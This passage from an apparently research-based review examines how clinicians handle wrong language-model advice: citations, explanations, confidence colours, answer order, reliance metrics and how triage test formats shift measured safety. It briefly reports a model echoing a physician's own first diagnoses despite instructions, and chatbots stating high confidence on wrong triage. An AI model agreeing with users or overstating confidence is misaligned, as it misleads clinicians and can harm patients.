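But the program clearly influenced the estimates. In a statistical model of the final answers, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the program's prediction 0.44. Ignoring the model's constant term, an expert who first said 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would finish at about 29%. That is less than halfway to the prediction, but far enough for her to cross the 25% line and approve a sample that contained too few tumour cells. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses can't compromise like this, which is one reason to be careful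 about applying the 7% to language models.

Time pressure did not change the number of reversals, which was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown. The average distance from the true value in these cases was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases on each side, this difference could be partly chance, but across all the images, experts also moved significantly further towards the program's estimate when they were short of time. More experienced experts moved less.

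### Errors in a draft

Much of the work clinicians give to language models is writing, and the doctor's job is then to check the draft. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a medRxiv preprint from October 2026 that tested this kind of checking with real patients in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to a discharge summary that staff assembled from a standard template or to one that a language model drafted and a clinician reviewed. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with a model's draft.

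Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but they left in 4 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support (18%) and 16 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (73%). Unsupported statements probably stand out to the person who treated the child, while a wrong expansion of an abbreviation such as "MS" is easy to mistake for a routine edit.

None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that reviewers rated as seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but when a serious error doesn't occur in 58 cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The trial took place at one hospital, and about a quarter of the children were missing from the analysis. The trial's great advantage over the vignette experiments is that the model made these errors itself, during ordinary work.

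Clinicians also miss content that a draft leaves out. *CARE* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment in which three clinicians compared model-written summaries with the original text and highlighted important sentences missing from the summaries. Without software to flag omissions, they found 50.4% of these sentences. Three people are too few for a reliable rate, but these clinicians were told to look for omissions, whereas a doctor signing a summary at the end of a shift might not check for them.

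### Corrections and new errors

A hospital needs to know whether clinicians pick up more errors from a model than it helps them correct. Schemmer and colleagues defined two ratios for calculating this in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions. Both ratios require the clinician to answer once alone and again after seeing the advice.

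Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, measures how often clinicians accept a correction that they need. It covers only the cases in which the clinician's first answer was wrong and the model was right:

RAIR = cases in which the clinician switches to the right answer / all cases with a wrong clinician and a right model

Relative self-reliance, or RSR, measures how often clinicians resist a wrong suggestion. It covers only the cases in which the clinician's first answer was right and the model was wrong:

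RSR = cases in which the clinician keeps the right answer / all cases with a right clinician and a wrong model

Call the number of cases in the first group A and the number in the second group B. Before seeing the advice, clinicians are right in all of the B cases and none of the A cases. Afterwards, they are right in A × RAIR of the first group and B × RSR of the second. If nothing changes in the cases where clinician and model were both right or both wrong, the advice changes the number of right answers by:

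Net effect = A × RAIR − B × (1 − RSR)

The first term is the number of errors the advice corrects, and the second is the number of new errors it causes. The table gives an invented example with 200 disagreements and a RAIR of 0.64. Its last two rows swap the numbers of A and B cases to represent a better model.

| Clinician wrong, model right (A) | Clinician right, model wrong (B) | RSR | Errors corrected | New errors | Net effect |
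|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | 0.65 | 51 | 42 | +9 |
| 80 | 120 | 0.35 | 51 | 78 | −27 |
| 120 | 80 | 0.65 | 77 | 28 | +49 |
| 120 | 80 | 0.35 | 77 | 52 | +25 |

The model and the clinicians' willingness to accept its corrections are the same in the first two rows, so whether the advice helps or harms depends only on how often clinicians keep their own right answers. With these numbers, they need to keep about 57% of those answers for the benefit to equal the harm.

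In the last row, average accuracy rises even though clinicians give in to nearly two-thirds of the wrong suggestions and make 52 errors they would not have made alone. A study that reported only average accuracy would show a gain of 25 right answers but not the 52 patients affected by new errors.

The pathology experiment had a similar result. With the program's help, the experts' average distance from the true value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But among the assessments that crossed the 25% line to agree with the program, 38 changes were harmful and 29 were helpful. Moving an estimate from 60% to 70% when the true value is 75% improves the average without affecting any decision, while a much smaller change near the 25% line can affect what happens to the patient.

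The formula leaves some things out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists the possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, including one in which the person and the software are both wrong but the final answer is right. Neither ratio counts this. It could happen if an implausible suggestion made a doctor reread the chart and notice what she had missed. The formula also treats all errors as equal, so 51 corrected minor errors would outweigh 42 new fatal ones. A hospital could weight each error by its severity before adding them up.

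Improving one ratio can also worsen the other. In an experiment in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples made people more likely to accept right advice but less likely to reject wrong advice. A hospital that measured only RAIR would count this change as an improvement.

### Ignored advice and real errors

Clinicians also reject good advice, which can also harm patients. Rosbach and colleagues note that their experts seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimates, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access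 to it. The physicians in the NOHARM experiment also left good recommendations unused.

The invented example has the same problem, because at a RAIR of 0.64 clinicians turn down more than a third of the corrections they need. In the table's last row, they get 105 of the 200 disagreements right, more than the 80 they would have got alone but fewer than the model's 120. *Explain To Decide* (2023) uses the term "complementary team performance" for when a person and a system do better together than either does alone. Telling doctors to be more sceptical may not achieve this, because they may also become sceptical of the model's right answers.

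It is uncertain how far the experimental rates apply to ordinary practice. Wrong advice was very common in these experiments, affecting half of the cases in the flawed-advice group in Pakistan and 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. A good system in a clinic should give wrong advice less often.

Doctors may accept a larger or smaller share of errors in practice than in trials. They may be more alert when errors are frequent and miss more of them when they are rare, as Wu and colleagues warn. Planted errors may also be more obvious than real ones, because researchers need cases with a definite right answer and errors that a competent doctor could recognise. If so, the trials underestimate how often doctors accept real errors. On the other hand, a doctor with a written vignette can't examine the patient, repeat a blood test or ask a colleague, any of which might expose a wrong answer.

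Doctors may not learn a system's weaknesses as they use it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes what are probably the same experiments. Doctors trusted an AI's classification of patients over the evidence in front of them, even in an experiment where the treatment had no effect. Learning from the evidence may be even harder in a clinic, because a doctor often doesn't find out what happened to the patient.

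It is also unclear whether clinicians accept wrong answers from language models more often than from older software. The models' fluent, assured wording could plausibly make wrong advice more persuasive, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. The radiologists who followed wrong mammogram ratings did so after seeing only a suggested category, without any fluent text.

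## Do citations, explanations and warnings help clinicians reject wrong answers?

If clinicians accept too many wrong answers, a hospital can change how the software presents its advice. It can show sources, ask the model to explain its reasoning, colour doubtful advice red, or hide the advice until clinicians have written down their own view. Any of these changes might help them tell right advice from wrong. But a change might also make them trust all of the advice more. They would then correct more of their own errors (higher RAIR) and adopt more of the model's (lower RSR). A change that made them trust all of it less would do the opposite.

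### Citations

A citation lets a doctor compare an answer with a document she already trusts. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians use citations in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, an assistant for skin disease that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, checks whether it has found enough, and searches again if it hasn't. It then answers and lists the passages it used. The answers were generated by Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers.

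The 46 physicians came from 21 countries and answered 16 multiple-choice questions each, which gave 736 decisions. They first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and marked each passage as supporting the answer or not. They could keep or change their own choice only after marking the passages.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones, and only one of the 46 did worse with CORA than without it. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%. Both figures changed a great deal with the physicians' opinion of the citations:

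| | At least one citation seemed to support the advice | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a passage seemed to support the advice, physicians followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong. This was reasonable on average, because in the disagreements in the table, CORA was right 84% of the time when a citation seemed supportive and 67% when none did. Physicians who saw apparent support corrected 93 wrong answers but gave up 15 right ones. Those 15 were among the 17 right answers that physicians gave up for wrong advice overall. The other six of the 23 reversals must have happened when CORA agreed with the physician's right answer, so they may be slips.

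A passage can seem to prove a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that some passages covered the right disease or drug but lacked the fact that settled the question. In the chest-pain example, a guideline passage that recommends nitroglycerin would be genuine and on topic, but the doctor couldn't learn about the sildenafil from it.

The RSR figures come from only 48 decisions. If one more physician had kept a right answer against advice that appeared supported, the 34.8% would have risen by more than four points. The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 17% to 53%, while the interval for advice without apparent support runs from 79% to 100%. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain.

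A bigger problem is that the researchers did not randomise the support. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read its citations generously. Her rating would then be a result of her being persuaded rather than its cause. Wrong answers with plausible citations may also have come up more often on harder questions, where physicians were less sure.

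The experiment also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show whether citations make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues propose testing this by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only match the topic, or contradict them, and with no passages.

In some ways, the study tested citations under more favorable conditions than a clinic would offer. Every physician had to open and rate each passage, which a busy doctor might skip. The questions came only from the 45% of the original set for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient. The researchers also hid the names of the sources, so physicians could not trust a weak passage just because it came from a well-known guideline. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people without medical training reported more trust in answers with citations, even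 when the citations were random.

They suggest requiring an explicit check before a doctor changes her answer. This may not be enough, since these physicians had already rated every passage when they made their harmful changes. They also suggest flagging weak searches and showing whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject. These measures seem more useful, but software would have to judge correctly how well the sources support the answer, and nobody has shown here that it can.

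Retrieval can be useful even if citations don't help doctors catch errors, because it can reduce the number of wrong answers the model gives. Doctors get this benefit whether or not they open the sources. On questions from case reports published after the models' training ended, retrieval raised GPT-5's accuracy from 77.1% to 80.5% and the weaker Gemma 3's from 37.5% to 60.2%. These figures again cover only the questions for which the search found enough evidence.

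### Explanations

A doctor might also judge an answer by the reasoning behind it. Researchers tested this with image-reading software before language models were common. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, summarise a randomised experiment from 2023 in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI advice. The advice made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

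Such explanations often highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a highlighted image raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

Language models can explain an answer in sentences, which sounds more useful than highlighting part of a scan. The best test of whether such explanations help is a randomised experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases, typing each diagnosis in their own words, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case included a short description and at least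 one scan.

A control group worked without a language model. The other groups each saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

| Format of the advice | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control, in points (95% confidence interval) | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
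|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 90.8% | 30.4% |

The last two columns cover cases in which the diagnosis and its explanation were both right or both wrong. Radiologists followed wrong advice almost exactly as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the diagnosis alone, so the table gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. Step-by-step reasoning did lead to the best overall accuracy.

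Radiologists in the step-by-step group also don't seem to have used the reasoning to check the diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right, they followed the advice 94.0% of the time if the reasoning contained an error and 90.8% of the time if it was sound. In the other two groups, a faulty explanation lowered acceptance of a right diagnosis by 9 to 13 percentage points.

Part of the benefit probably came from better advice. Asking the model for step-by-step reasoning changed which cases it got right as well as what it wrote. Spitzer and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only cases the model got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The radiologists' accuracy was then 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

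This check is limited because it excludes the cases in which the formats differed most. A separate analysis of all the cases, which adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so the format may have some benefit beyond the model's accuracy. But accuracy above 89% in the matched cases suggests that the model was right in most of them, so they provide little evidence about wrong advice.

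Radiologists did badly with the list of five diagnoses when its first choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other diagnoses. This is plausible, and it matters because clinicians often ask chatbots for such lists. But the first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis appeared lower down. The step-by-step format was wrong in only four cases, so a few unusually tempting errors could explain much of the difference between the formats.

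The experiment also didn't record what radiologists thought before they saw the advice, so a radiologist who would have made the same mistake alone counts as having followed the model.

A doctor may not be able to check an answer by reading the model's reasoning. Bokov and colleagues cite evidence that a model's written reasoning can justify an answer after the fact, when other information led to it. They also cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses on screen, even though the explanations contained errors serious enough to matter. A good argument may make a wrong diagnosis harder to reject.

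### Confidence colours and warnings

A notice that AI can make mistakes appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help a doctor tell them apart. At most, it can make her more careful in general. To help her tell which answers are wrong, a warning has to appear more often beside wrong answers than beside right ones.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June preprint by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), tested both kinds of signal together. It used 72 AI-trained physicians, advice from ChatGPT-5.1 and planted errors in three of the six vignettes, a design similar to that of the group's earlier flawed-advice trial in Pakistan.

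Half of the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw a fixed figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage and a traffic light that varied by case. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the traffic light's colour was based on the average of three ratings of confidence in the advice, one each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

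The light was red if this average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%. If the usual accuracy were 90%, for example, an average of 88% would give a red light and 92% an orange one. Models often state confidence close to 90%, so a small change in the ratings could change the colour.

The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals made no difference to the three cases with sound advice, the gain was about 15 points on the three with flawed advice. In the group's earlier trial, the equivalent estimate was that flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points, so the signals might prevent roughly half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and physicians.

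The abstract doesn't report results separately for sound and flawed advice, so the gain could have another cause. A green or orange light may have led some physicians to use sound advice they would otherwise have ignored. The signals may also have lowered trust in all the advice, which can raise the average score when half of it is wrong.

Suppose a warning makes physicians more sceptical of all advice, so that they score 20 points higher when the advice is wrong and 5 points lower when it is right. The warning would raise their average score by 7.5 points in a trial where half of the advice is wrong, but lower it by 2.5 points in a clinic where one answer in ten is wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show why a hospital can't use the overall result to decide whether to adopt the traffic light.

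The planted errors may also have made the light look better than it would be in practice. The three rating models had not made those errors, so they had a fair chance of detecting them. They might miss an error that all three would make, or one caused by a missing document such as the sildenafil letter.

The researchers also showed physicians a constant accuracy figure to remind them that ChatGPT is fallible, but a high figure might have reassured them instead. The trial can't show which effect the figure had, because every physician who saw the traffic light also saw the figure.

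A hospital could also hide uncertain advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. AI did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight. It worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made performance worse. Rajpurkar proposed showing AI advice to clinicians only when they are unsure. This would spare them some bad advice, but it would not help a doctor who is confidently wrong.

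A warning can also change how clinicians feel about a recommendation without changing whether they accept it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment with mostly nurses, found that participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Trust can also fall too far. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases in which clinicians' trust dropped sharply after they saw an error, even though the system was performing as well as expected.

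### Answering before seeing the advice

When a doctor reads the model's answer before forming her own diagnosis, she may use it as her starting point and look for findings that fit it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. For example, if she first reads that the patient is having a heart attack, she may never consider a torn aorta. If she had already written down that she suspected a torn aorta, the disagreement would give her a reason to check.

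*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared consulting a language model before answering a case with consulting it afterwards. The 70 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. In the AI-first group, physicians pasted in the case and read the model's analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, they answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted in the case and their answers.

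The model gave its own analysis and could then produce a table showing where it and the physician agreed or disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. Physicians could ask it further questions before submitting a final answer.

The average score was 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the AI-second group. The adjusted difference of 3.0 points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The AI-first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, and this difference was statistically significant. The trial therefore does not support the idea that committing to an answer before consulting the AI leads to better decisions.

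Both groups did better than the 75% that physicians scored before seeing any AI advice. That baseline comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so part of this group's improvement may come from having a second look at the case.

The trial is a weak test of protection against wrong advice because the researchers did not plant errors and the model did well on these vignettes, so physicians had few wrong answers to reject. In the AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Eleven of those 12 scores fell by only one point out of four.

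Consulting the model second also affected its answers. In a random sample of 29 cases from each group, Everett and colleagues found that the model's list contained all three of the physician's first diagnoses in 3% of the AI-first cases and 48% of the AI-second cases. Models tend to agree with their users, and this one sometimes did so even when instructed to ignore the physician's answer. A doctor who wrongly suspects acid reflux could therefore get the same diagnosis from the model in what looks like an independent second opinion.

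A simple fix is for the software to save the doctor's answer, send the model only the case, and compare the two answers afterwards. The model can't copy an answer it hasn't received, though Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of wrong advice, although their AI was not a language model. They asked 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. All participants read that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, then zero.

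Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation. In the last ten recordings, where every recommendation was wrong, 52.1% of this group's final answers were correct, compared with 64.6% for participants who saw the recommendation first. Because there were only two possible answers, these figures are also the rates at which participants rejected the wrong advice. Answering first didn't protect participants as the researchers had expected, but with 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the results don't establish that it does harm.

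Participants who answered first became less confident in their initial answers as the AI got worse, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the software. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when they were asked directly.

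*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports more encouraging results. Clinicians with AI had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases, compared with 37.2% for those without it. The AI rarely turned a right first answer into a wrong one, but there were few cases where it could have. If clinicians alone are right in 37% of cases and the model, GPT-5, is wrong in 23%, only about 9% of cases would combine a right clinician with a wrong model, assuming their errors are unrelated.

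Answering first also takes time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI-second group spent an average of 688 seconds on each case and the AI-first group 631. This 57-second difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. For a doctor who used the system for 20 patients in a shift, the extra time would be 19 to 31 minutes, though it might be less if she had to write down her assessment anyway.

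Doctors who settle on an answer before seeing advice may resist good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards.

### Better judgement or a change in trust

A remedy improves a doctor's judgement if it widens the gap between how often she accepts right advice and how often she accepts wrong advice. In the CORA study, this gap was narrower when a citation appeared to support the advice. Physicians then accepted 77% of the right advice that they needed and 65% of the wrong advice that contradicted a right answer, a gap of 12 points. Without apparent support, they accepted 34% and 8%, a gap of 26 points. The numbers are too small for the exact gaps to be reliable, but physicians seem to have treated citations mainly as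 a reason to trust the advice.

In the radiology experiment, the gap was about 60 points both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning may still be worth requesting because it can make the model's answers more accurate. The list of five had a gap of only 8 points, which makes it hard to recommend as a safeguard, even though that figure is based on few wrong cases.

General warnings and accuracy figures are the same for every answer, so they can only raise or lower trust in all answers together. Case-specific confidence signals are the most promising of these remedies because they can, in principle, raise trust in right advice and lower it in wrong advice. The traffic-light trial is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because it lacks separate results for sound and flawed advice.

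Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice is now justified more by the record it creates than by protection from wrong advice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians using a conversational AI became more confident even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one. A doctor in that position is unlikely to report a problem, but a hospital that has saved her first answer can detect and count the change.

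## Why does a model's measured safety change with the format of the test?

Before a hospital puts a system into use, it has no saved answers from its doctors to compare, so it has to rely on tests of the model. The error rate on these tests can depend heavily on how the researchers ask for the answer. In a forced-choice format, the model must pick one of a few listed options. In a free-text format, it answers in its own words, and a person or another model then scores the answer.

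The best-documented dispute over this effect concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the general public in January 2026. It is a consumer tool rather than clinical decision support, because no clinician reviews its advice before it reaches the patient. But researchers test models for hospital triage in much the same way. Both sides also published their prompts and the models' answers, so readers can see where the numbers came from.

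### The ChatGPT Health study

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each of the 60 versions by changing the patient's race and sex, adding an obstacle to getting care, and adding a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms. They collected the resulting 960 responses between 9 and 11 January.

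Three physicians decided the right level of urgency for each vignette, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer, which was D for only four vignettes. Those four described two patients, each with and without test results. One was a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The other was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

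ChatGPT Health answered four vignettes in 16 variants each, and it under-triaged the patient in 33 of the 64 responses (51.6%). Each time it chose C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Of the 33 responses, 28 were for the asthma patient (13 of 16 with test results and 15 of 16 without). The other five were for the patient with ketoacidosis, all of them among the 16 responses with test results.

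A peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, so the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to these. Including them lowers the under-triage rate from 51.6% to 17% (33 of 192). The reviewer also objected that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, because most of the variations made little difference to the answer. The 51.6% is therefore better evidence of a serious failure with one asthma patient than of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies.

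The rate also depends on which cases had only one right answer. For 24 vignettes, including one about appendicitis and one about a possibly infected joint, the physicians accepted both C and D, and 99.5% of ChatGPT Health's responses counted as correct. Advice to see a doctor within 48 hours therefore counted as acceptable for appendicitis but as a dangerous error for asthma. Each decision may be clinically sound, but moving one patient between the groups would change the headline rate a great deal. Without the asthma patient, it would have been five of 32, or 16%.

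### The answer template

The researchers put every vignette into the same template. Its parts, in order, were:

| Part of the prompt | Consequence for the test |
|---|---|
| A request for help with what the results mean and how urgently to act | The patient asks about urgency outright. |
| An instruction to use only the information in the message | The model should not assume further facts about the patient. |
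| Age and sex, and in some variants race and a reassuring remark from family or friends | The researchers can measure whether these details change the answer. |
| Symptoms and history and, in half of the vignettes, vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results | Someone has already chosen and organised the relevant facts. |
| In some variants, an obstacle to getting care | The researchers can measure whether this changes the answer. |
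| An explanation of no more than 150 words | The model has little room to discuss alternatives. |
| One letter from A to D | Advice that depends on a further fact has to become a single level. |
| Confidence from 0 to 100% | The researchers can compare stated confidence with accuracy. |
| An instruction to choose a level even if the model would normally ask questions | The model can't find out anything that the vignette leaves out. |

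The opening line of the symptom-only version still refers to "these results", although the message contains none. More importantly, the last line forbids asking the patient questions, which is what a triage nurse would do first.

The confidence line was of little use. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79.3% when it chose the right level and 76.1% when it didn't, and confidence no longer predicted accuracy when the researchers compared responses to the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used a similar template with 112 psychiatric vignettes. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

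A reviewer asked Ramaswamy and colleagues to let the model answer freely and then sort its answers into the four levels. They replied that they had tested only one template, and that single-letter answers made the results reproducible and less subjective. But they added a warning that the format might miss hedged advice covering several possibilities. They argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, because real patients give messier and less complete information than a vignette does.

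That last argument is weak because, although real patients do leave things out, a chatbot can ask about what is missing, and the template prevents it from asking. The study does not show which effect is larger. According to Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners, OpenAI also responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health.

### Two replications with opposite results

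The title of *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) states the conclusion of the paper's first version, from March. The researchers could not use ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google directly. They wrote their own 17 cases, with help from language models and under a physician's direction. With an exam-style template like the original, the models chose the right level 63.6% of the time. When they removed the template and sent the kind of message a patient might type, the figure rose to 70.1%.

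They then took a single asthma case and changed only the answer format. Each model answered 25 times in each format, and the table shows how often it recommended emergency care:

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 (24%) | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 (0%) | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
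| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models consistently gave the right advice in their own words but usually or always failed when they had to choose a lettered answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded that the forced choice caused the failures. They also suspected that the instruction to use only the information in the message suppressed the models' medical knowledge, but it had no consistent effect when they tested it. On a small set of emergency prompts, GPT-5.2's correct answers fell from seven to five out of ten, Gemini 3 Flash's rose from five to six, and both Claude models got all ten right with or without the instruction.

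The asthma result comes from one case. Asking the same question 25 times shows how consistently a model answers it, but gives little evidence of how the model would answer for other patients.

The first version also contained evidence against its title. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 all 16 variants of the original symptom-only asthma vignette, using the original template, which required a letter as the answer. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care every time, while ChatGPT Health had done so once. The prompts and answer format were the same, so the difference must come from the model, the way OpenAI had set up the product, or both. In their study log, Ramaswamy and colleagues list a smaller model, gpt-5-mini, as the one behind ChatGPT Health.

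Claude Opus, which was perfect on the replication's own asthma case, chose emergency care in only seven of the 16 original variants. The ranking of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus therefore reversed between two fairly similar asthma patients. On the original symptom-only ketoacidosis vignette, Claude Opus chose emergency care in all eight variants without the reassuring remark from family or friends, but in only one of the eight with it. The effect of this remark looks like a real weakness rather than a quirk of the answer format, since people often tell a chatbot that their family thinks they are fine.

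The paper's revised version adds a second study, which uses the original 60 vignettes and varies the wording and the answer format separately. For the patient-style wording, the researchers rewrote each vignette as an everyday message but kept all the clinical facts. A physician reviewed the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight of them. Six models answered each vignette twice in three of the four combinations of wording and answer format, and once in the fourth, which paired the original wording with free-text answers.

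| Wording | Answer | Right level, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original template with forced letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style | Forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

This time the most natural format gave the worst results. Free text barely changed overall accuracy with the original wording, but lowered it by nearly six points with patient-style wording. The emergency rates changed much more, although each is based on only 24 or 48 answers about the same two patients.

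These six models saw only one variant of each vignette, without the added remarks and obstacles, so the 17% doesn't show that they are three times safer than ChatGPT Health. The closest comparison is 17% with 25%, because ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies in that variant.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that their evidence doesn't support the general claim that natural conversation corrects models' triage errors. They give several reasons why the results of their two studies differ. Some of the patient-style messages in the first study left out measurements, while those in the second kept every fact. The first study also removed the template's instructions and the requirement to answer with a letter together, so it could not separate their effects. In both studies, a program could read the letter answers directly, but somebody had to interpret the prose answers.

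### Scoring prose on a four-point scale

Two language models acted as judges and assigned each free-text answer a letter. On the four emergency vignettes with patient-style wording, half of their labels were below D, all of them C. Neither judge classified any answer as telling a patient with an emergency to stay at home or wait for weeks.

For the symptom-only ketoacidosis vignette, the models typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones now and be seen the same day. They told the patient to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if checking was impossible. The judges often labeled these answers C because the researchers had told them to score the main recommendation and ignore conditional advice. When the same message ended with a request for one letter, the models chose D all 12 times.

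The scale has no level for advice to be seen the same day, which is more urgent than C, which allows up to 48 hours, and less urgent than D. A judge has to round it up or down, and judges differ. With the original wording, one judge classified one of six free-text answers to this vignette as emergency advice, and the other classified five of the six that way. The under-triage rate for those answers was therefore 83% according to the first judge and 17% according to the second. The judges disagreed on only 11.5% of answers across the study, but that low overall rate is not reassuring about the emergencies.

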